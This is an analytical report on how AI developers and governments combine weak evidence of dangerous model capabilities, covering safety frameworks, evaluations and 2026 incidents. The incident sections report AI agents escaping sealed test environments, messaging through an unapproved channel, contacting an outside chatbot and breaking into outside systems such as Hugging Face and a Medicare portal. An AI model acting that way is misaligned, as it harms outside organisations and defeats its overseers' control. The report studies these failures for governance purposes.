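OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff run automated tests and compile the results into a report on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then decides that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs closer study.

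Each review covers a new model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported the group's finding that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A review that starts afresh leaves out what the company learned from earlier models. Suppose three of the five positives come from one model and two from its successor, which can do everything the older model could. The first three positives raise the probability that the older model has the capability from 5% to 29.6%. The successor should therefore start at 29.6% or higher, and its own two positives should raise that to at least 62.7%. A board that goes back to 5% for every new model reaches only 17.4%.

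Recording results only as pass or fail hides how close a model came to the threshold. Suppose a capable model scores above the indicative threshold 30% of the time, just below it 50% of the time, and far below it 20% of the time. For a harmless model, the figures are 2%, 25% and 73%. A near miss is twice as likely from a capable model as from a harmless one, so five near misses should raise the estimated probability that the model is capable from 5% to 62.7%. But if the board records only "not passed", each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 (70% over 98%), and a correct calculation from five such results lowers the estimate to 1.0%.

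OpenAI's framework used to have Low and Medium levels too. The 2025 version dropped them because they had no operational role. Reviewers still see the scores, but the official finding no longer changes when a model's abilities rise to just below High.

Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a large change made in small steps. NASA did something similar when it judged new O-ring damage against the damage it had already accepted. Suppose a developer orders a full review only when a model is at least 25% better than its predecessor, and every release is 10% better. The tenth release is then 2.6 times as good as the model before the series, but the developer has not ordered a full review of any of the ten. If the developer instead compares each release with the last model it fully reviewed, the third release triggers a new review.

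A review tied to model releases can also miss changes between releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before. AISI warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that notable jumps in capability don't always come with a new model release.

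Developers also treat biology, hacking and AI research as separate risks. If a different team handles each one, every team can approve a release that the company as a whole should delay. Suppose three teams each put the chance of a dangerous capability in their own area at 17.4%, and the action threshold is 40%. If the three capabilities are independent, the chance that the model has at least one of them is 43.6%. Models with one of these capabilities probably tend to have the others too, which would make the figure lower. A single committee like OpenAI's can make this calculation, but only if the teams report probabilities and not just "below threshold".

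### A biology trial with no significant difference

Boards can lose evidence in the same way when they treat "not statistically significant" as "no evidence", whether a trial tests a heart drug or measures how much AI helps people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

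The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped people finish (p = 0.759).

However, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a moderate benefit, such as a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, the observed split is about 0.4 times as probable if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, and about 0.7 times as probable if AI multiplies the odds by 1.4. The main outcome is therefore modest evidence against a large benefit and very weak evidence against a small one.

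However, people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the result has a likelihood ratio of up to about 4.5 in favour of a benefit. A board that recorded both this result and the earlier one as "not significant" would miss that they point in opposite directions and that the cell culture result is stronger evidence.

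The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people produced all the results and had to pass the earlier steps in a task to reach the later ones.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. If we start from even odds, that probability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6, which is stronger evidence than two positive results in the running example but weaker than three.

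Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, which weakens it as evidence. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, which makes the results for single tasks harder to interpret. A small benefit does not establish a dangerous capability, since OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires "meaningful" help that enables novices to create known threats. The upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large average benefit unlikely, at least for models of mid-2025 and users with four hours of training, but the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A board should therefore consider it more likely that AI helps novices somewhat and less likely that those models helped them enormously.

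A board should also count evidence from other kinds of test. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's December 2025 finding that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. This is compatible with Hong's trial, though the two seem to conflict, because writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills. Hong's participants with AI were more likely to get started, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. A board that averaged the two findings into "mixed evidence on biology" would miss the more useful conclusion that AI helped more with planning than with laboratory work.

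### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework allows reviewers to combine evidence but doesn't require them to. The Safety Advisory Group's decision should reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Yet if no automated test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend "no further action", even if five tests fell just short.

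Other provisions make that less likely. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to bring them out. The group can ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. But the framework doesn't specify how likely this must be, or how to combine several results into one probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, keeps the older document as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

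Anthropic comes closer to requiring a cumulative assessment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, presents the evidence for each type of threat, and assesses the overall risk. It must also review how practices have changed since the last report, which makes it harder for standards to slip unnoticed.

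Between regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Several small capability gains can therefore add up to trigger an analysis, unless the company publishes a separate analysis for each one. In that case, the baseline for comparison rises with each release, and only the regular Risk Report would cover the total change.

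One way to meet the policy's threshold for AI research is for AI progress to become twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. This criterion depends on a trend, so a single model's score can't meet it. But the policy doesn't prescribe how to combine different kinds of evidence, so Anthropic could list ten weak results in a Risk Report and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

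### Cybersecurity results and OpenAI's response

Cybersecurity evaluations provide the best-dated series of results to compare with a developer's decisions. AISI estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured in human expert time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. It also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that they must attack in many steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range.

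| Date | Test results | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that task length doubles every 8 months | – |
| February 2026 | AISI's internal estimate falls to 4.7 months | Treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes the 32-step range | – |
| May 2026 | AISI reports that a newer Mythos Preview completes both ranges; Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both earlier trends | – |
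| 7 August 2026 | Early internal tests of Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical; pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | More tests and expert assessments of Astra | Designates Astra as Critical |

Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. So AISI's February estimate was a large revision, and the next models exceeded it. The institute said it was unclear whether these results were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

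There were good reasons for this caution. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have measured human completion times. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite could not measure how much better the model was than one that could only just solve them. Another perfect score would add almost nothing to the estimate. A reviewer who compares models only by their scores could mistake a tie at 100% for a lack of progress.

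AISI also calculated from METR's separate software tests that task length was doubling every 4.2 months. AISI's own pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. These checks make it unlikely that a single unusual model or test suite explains the rapid growth, but they don't establish whether growth sped up again in the spring.

OpenAI first treated a model as High before the spring results, so it didn't lag behind them. Those results also shouldn't have led it straight to a finding of Critical. AISI's ranges were small, undefended networks in which the attacker already had access, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems. A model well short of Critical could complete the ranges, so success on them is weak evidence of Critical capability.

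OpenAI responded quickly to Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion that the company had reached the night before. While its evaluations were still preliminary, OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

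The September finding drew on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

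This is good practice, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI is good at adding up weak evidence. The expert assessments came close to demonstrating the ability that defines the Critical threshold, so a board could have reached the same conclusion from them alone. A better test would be a model with many moderately worrying results and no such demonstration. Danger is also unusually easy to notice in cybersecurity, because anyone can check whether an attack works. There is no equivalent check for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

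### Action before proof

Developers have several times taken precautions before they had proof, which we would not expect if they generally under-reacted to weak evidence. OpenAI took early precautions with Astra, and in June 2025 it described stronger biology safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case about the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. But Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage on 10 February, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

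A developer gives up less by taking these precautions than by stopping. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding, and called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Before the release, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and judged its safeguards sufficient, as its framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI's early action is therefore good evidence that it responds to uncertain results by adding safeguards, but weaker evidence that it would give up a release because of such results.

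### A changed rule at Anthropic

On 24 February, two weeks after the note on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version had promised that, if the company couldn't implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

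Anthropic's explanation is about the effect of acting, not the probability of danger. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the pause may make the world less safe. With the earlier losses of 2 for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, the action threshold is 40%. If competitors would cause half of the harm anyway, pausing prevents a loss of only 1.5, and the threshold rises to 57%. A reviewer who puts the probability of danger at 45.7% after four positive results would act under the first threshold but not the second.

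Anthropic loosened its promise in the same month that it reported growing difficulty in ruling out a dangerous capability. Its stated concern had, if anything, risen, but an observer who watched only the commitments could easily conclude that it had fallen.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's policy change broke promises many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's new safety roadmap are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic still promises delay in one case. If it has a model capable of automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

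A looser commitment can also make misaggregation harder to detect, because outsiders have no fixed rule that shows when the developer should have acted. A developer that has failed to add up its evidence can always say that acting alone would have done no good.

### New reviews and shared thresholds since October 2026

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model's cybersecurity rating was Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Again, the evidence was strong enough to show the danger without anyone having to combine small results.

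OpenAI has also changed its procedure. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered its Preparedness Framework, mostly from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient.

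Reviewing the same model several times should make it easier to notice evidence that builds up during development. But a reviewer could correctly assess the combined effect of four layers of safeguards and still underestimate what the model can do if they don't also add up the warnings.

Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt the same capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A common scale would let reviewers follow a trend across many models, and common rules would weaken the argument that it is pointless for one developer to act alone. However, perplexity doesn't measure any particular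 danger, and OpenAI accepts that such measures don't guarantee that people can control a model.

### Which explanations the record supports

The public record clearly supports missing evidence as a reason for slow responses. AISI had an internal estimate of 4.7 months in February but didn't publish it until May. During those three months, an outside reviewer relying on AISI's earlier figure would have expected progress at little more than half the speed AISI had already measured. Anthropic's policy also lets the company redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, although it must disclose that each redaction exists.

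There is also good evidence that developers choose deliberately. Anthropic publicly explained why it would no longer commit to acting alone. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so waiting can also mean delaying a release rather than the safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and commercial pressure may have influenced decisions that they explain in other ways.

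The time-horizon estimates depend on the same few long tasks, so this overlap could justify some caution about them. It is a much weaker reason to discount the whole cyber series, which includes separate task suites, simulated networks and expert assessments.

The strongest hint that a developer underestimated a model comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Constantin reports him saying that the company hadn't monitored the model that broke into the software company Hugging Face in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. But we don't know which test results the company had at the time. Reviewers may have had several warnings and failed to combine them, misread one strong result, or never run the test that would have revealed the capability. The extra computing that monitoring requires may also have contributed. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for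 its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need.

The record shows that some procedures permit misaggregation, but not that it has happened. The companies may have internal records of what reviewers believed after each result. OpenAI's framework commits it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Someone with access could check whether the conclusions follow from the reviewers' own judgments, if the reviewers recorded more than "threshold not reached".

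## How governments have responded to accumulating incidents and results

Governments usually see less of the evidence than developers do, and see it later. In 2026 they had incidents to respond to as well as test results, because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got into the systems of real organisations while developers were testing or training the agents.

Such an incident shows that these models can break into a company's network. But a break-in that does little damage is still weak evidence about a larger question, such as whether developers will one day permanently lose control of a model. A government could correctly treat each incident as minor and still miss what the incidents imply together.

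### When each incident came to light

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | By 9 October | By 9 October |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Government 10 September, public 24 September |
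| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Break-in 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July |
| Meta's models enter real systems during tests | By late August | By late August | By late August |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |

Where the table has "by" before a date, the true date may be earlier. The news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* dates Google's incident to May, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first of Anthropic's cases to April. That case and the Medicare break-in had both happened by the end of June, but the public did not know about either.

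Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the company discovered that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The table also leaves out most of what OpenAI later found. California claims that by mid-November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but had told the state's investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim.

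OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If the 80 incidents came from that review, the company lost control in fewer than one run in ten million. Even at that low rate, the company should expect dozens more incidents from billions more runs under the same conditions. A regulator who hears about incidents one at a time, and never learns the number of runs, can't calculate the rate or how many more incidents to expect.

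### Fourteen weeks in the Medicare case

The Medicare case has the best public record, because in November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

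OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September. Apparently nobody knew about it for about the first eight of the fourteen weeks, only OpenAI knew for the next four, and the government knew for the last two but the public didn't.

OpenAI attributed its four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay was therefore deliberate, but the reason for it was poor, since an early warning takes little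 effort and a later email can correct it.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read it on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

The day before, a briefing for the responsible minister had described the incident as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. By then the public knew about the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had just disclosed six more. The rating was a reasonable measure of the damage to one agency, but it didn't measure how much another incident should raise the probability that OpenAI couldn't control its agents. The AI Safety Institute, probably the body best placed to consider that question, hadn't been involved.

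On 1 September, an Australian regulator could not have counted the Medicare incident, however well it reasoned, so this is not a case of the government misaggregating evidence. Ministers announced a taskforce and an urgent review within a week of being briefed.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before Hugging Face

The most plausible example of a failure to combine evidence in 2026 comes from OpenAI. By 26 May, agents under test had reached the open internet from an environment meant to be sealed off. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed. OpenAI blocked that access, but agents kept finding ways out through June.

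A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Staff traced it to agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that those in charge of the repair didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

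Suppose three groups of staff each start from a 5% probability of a serious break-out, and each sees a different sign with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each group correctly arrives at 9.5%. If the signs are independent, someone who knew about all three would arrive at 29.6%. With an action threshold of 20%, the company would be making a mistake by carrying on, even though each group would be right to do so given the one sign it saw.

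We can't tell whether that is what happened. The staff on call on 27 June may have known about the escapes in May and failed to combine them with that day's evidence, or they may never have heard about them. The evidence may also have been strong. An agent's escape from a sealed environment shows that the seal doesn't work, and a single case might have been enough reason to stop the test. Staff who let the test run would then have misjudged one strong piece of evidence, which is misperception rather than misaggregation.

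OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is harsher, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different failures, because ignoring a sign means seeing it and deciding to carry on, while a sign can be missed because nobody with the authority to stop the test heard of it.

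### Developers paused first

Developers stopped some of their own work before any government required it. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The EU's first formal letters, sent on 24 August, only asked for information.

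The pauses didn't end the incidents. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. That was still a great improvement on the eight weeks it had taken to discover the Medicare break-in.

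By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to the chatbot incident, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

Developers, unsurprisingly, responded faster than governments. They had the evidence first and could stop their own work without a new law or a hearing. But OpenAI's first pause came only after its agents had harmed another company, despite warnings in May and June.

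### The European Union

On 31 July, senior European Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). They could do little to require this at the time, because the Commission's AI Office did not gain the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models until two days later.

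The office first used this power on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. This second set was unrelated to the incidents, so counting it would overstate the EU's reaction to them.

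It is also unclear how much the letters required recipients to do. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer.

The EU went further on 6 November, when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Explaining the move to journalists in Lisbon, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how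 many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

The Commission was asking for the total. A regulator that had all the reports but failed to add them up wouldn't need to ask, so her account suggests that the Commission knew its evidence was incomplete. It could still have requested a count in August instead of ten weeks later.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission by 24 November. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales.

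The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

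If the companies are right, the EU could act on an incident only after a model had escaped, so it could not have acted on the signs in May and June, when a regulator could have done the most good.

### The United States

American states acted sooner than the federal government. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama sent the company a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation in September, issued its own subpoena later that month, and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

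California is suing OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, rather than a law about AI. It is seeking penalties, an injunction and an order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the suit singles the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

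New state laws deal only partly with unreleased models. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law covers developing models as well as releasing them, and that California's SB 53 counts the computing used to retrain a model toward whether the law covers it. In both states, however, the main disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

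In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, Kapko reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). By the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

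On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies signed voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The same day, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said the United States would not put on the brakes.

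### Australia, Britain and the US–China channel

Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The absence of a bill doesn't by itself show whether ministers are waiting for evidence, oppose a law or are busy with other legislation.

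The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could give each government evidence it would otherwise lack, but it doesn't restrict what developers may do.

### Why governments were slow

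| Cause of delay | Clearest example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power yet | The EU before 2 August | Strong, but it explains less than three weeks of delay after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Evidence not shared | The Medicare break-in | Strong, from dated emails |
| Avowed choice not to restrict | The US president | Strong, from his own statements |
| Deliberate waiting | The EU since August | Fairly good, because the Commission named the evidence it wanted and its next step |
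| Failure to combine | OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack | Possible, but no public record of what staff believed |

The EU sent a letter three weeks after gaining its new powers, and had held them for more than three months without opening formal proceedings. Most of its delay therefore came after it could have acted. Virkkunen said the first step is always a request for information, which an investigation may follow. The EU may therefore have been following standard procedure rather than judging that the replies were worth waiting for. The developers kept testing new models in the meantime, so waiting had a downside.

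Political pressure may also have raised the Commission's threshold for acting. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could add to tensions with Washington. If so, the Commission could have estimated the danger accurately and still not acted.

Trump's statements explain his opposition to AI restrictions but don't show how dangerous he thinks AI is. He may accept that the danger is considerable but oppose restrictions because he thinks slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Or he may oppose them because he thinks the danger is negligible, perhaps because he dismisses each incident separately.

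The AI Office lacked a count of incidents, may lack authority over unreleased models, and was waiting for replies. Any one of these could have delayed its decision, so we need not assume that its staff also combined the evidence badly, although we cannot rule that out.

### Records that could show a failure to combine

The Australian documents record to the minute when officials learned about the Medicare incident, and they rate its impact. As far as we know, they contain no estimate of how likely a worse incident was. Without one, nobody can check whether the officials gave the incidents the right combined weight.

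Suppose an official at the AI Office wants to know whether a developer has a general problem controlling its agents or has had a few isolated lapses. She starts with a 20% probability of a general problem. Four incident reports arrive, and she writes in the file that each was twice as likely if the problem is general. Her odds should go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Her next few entries would then distinguish the causes of delay:

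| What the file contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 33% after each of the four reports | Failure to combine, because she compared every report with the original 20% |
| Only two of the four reports, and an estimate of 50% | Evidence not shared |
| 80%, with a note that she will decide when the replies arrive on 24 November | Deliberate waiting |
| 80%, with a note that the office has no authority over unreleased models | No legal power |
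| 33%, with a note that all four incidents had the same cause | A correct discount for overlap, if the note is right |

Before each decision, she would have to write down the estimate, the strength of each report and the action she would take, and leave the earlier entries unchanged. OpenAI's staff can't now reconstruct how strong the alert of 27 June seemed at the time, because they know what happened two weeks later.

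The file should also identify the event she is estimating, such as another unauthorised entry into an outside organisation within three months. The same incident can accurately be called "low impact" because it did little harm and "very serious" because of what it suggests about the next one.

Such records can become public later. One senator's request led to the release of the Australian emails two months after the public learned of the break-in, and California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's records public. They could show what staff knew on 27 June, even if nobody wrote down a probability.

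## Methods that keep a running total

The AI Office official who wrote 33% after each of four reports could have combined them with just a calculator and reached 80%. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards designed a similar system in which people judge each piece of evidence and a machine combines their judgments.

### Edwards's system

Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, describes how the system, known as PIP, could warn of an enemy attack:

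1. Staff discard irrelevant reports and put the rest into a standard form.
2. Experts estimate how many times more probable each report would be under one hypothesis than under another. They don't estimate how probable the hypotheses are.
3. A computer multiplies the current odds by each ratio and uses the result as the prior odds for the next report.
4. A commander sees the odds and can overrule them if they are absurd.

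Edwards's team first tried asking for the probability of each report, but found this impossible. A report of candied edelweiss on a cake at a diplomatic reception is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. Such irrelevant details cancel out in the ratio of a report's probability if war is coming to its probability if war is not coming.

To test the system, the team invented a version of 1975 in which five wars were possible. They trained 34 students in its history and gave them 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, from spies, satellites and a missile-warning radar. The scenario writers made sure no report was conclusive. One group judged ratios for the computer to combine. The other groups combined the reports in their heads and stated the result as odds, probabilities, or a fair price for insurance against each war. The insurance group was Edwards's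 closest approximation to how commanders worked at the time. The table compares the typical odds of war against peace that each group reached from the same reports.

| Computer combines the ratios | People revise odds | People state probabilities | People price insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 to 19 | 1 to 6.0 | 1 to 4.0 | 1 to 4.2 |

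People who combined the reports in their heads moved only 27% to 42% as far as PIP on the log odds scale. Edwards therefore called PIP more than twice as efficient as its nearest competitor. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues repeated the comparison for a wider audience in *Probabilistic information processing systems* (1968), giving odds of 99 to 1 for PIP and 4.5 to 1 for the next best system.

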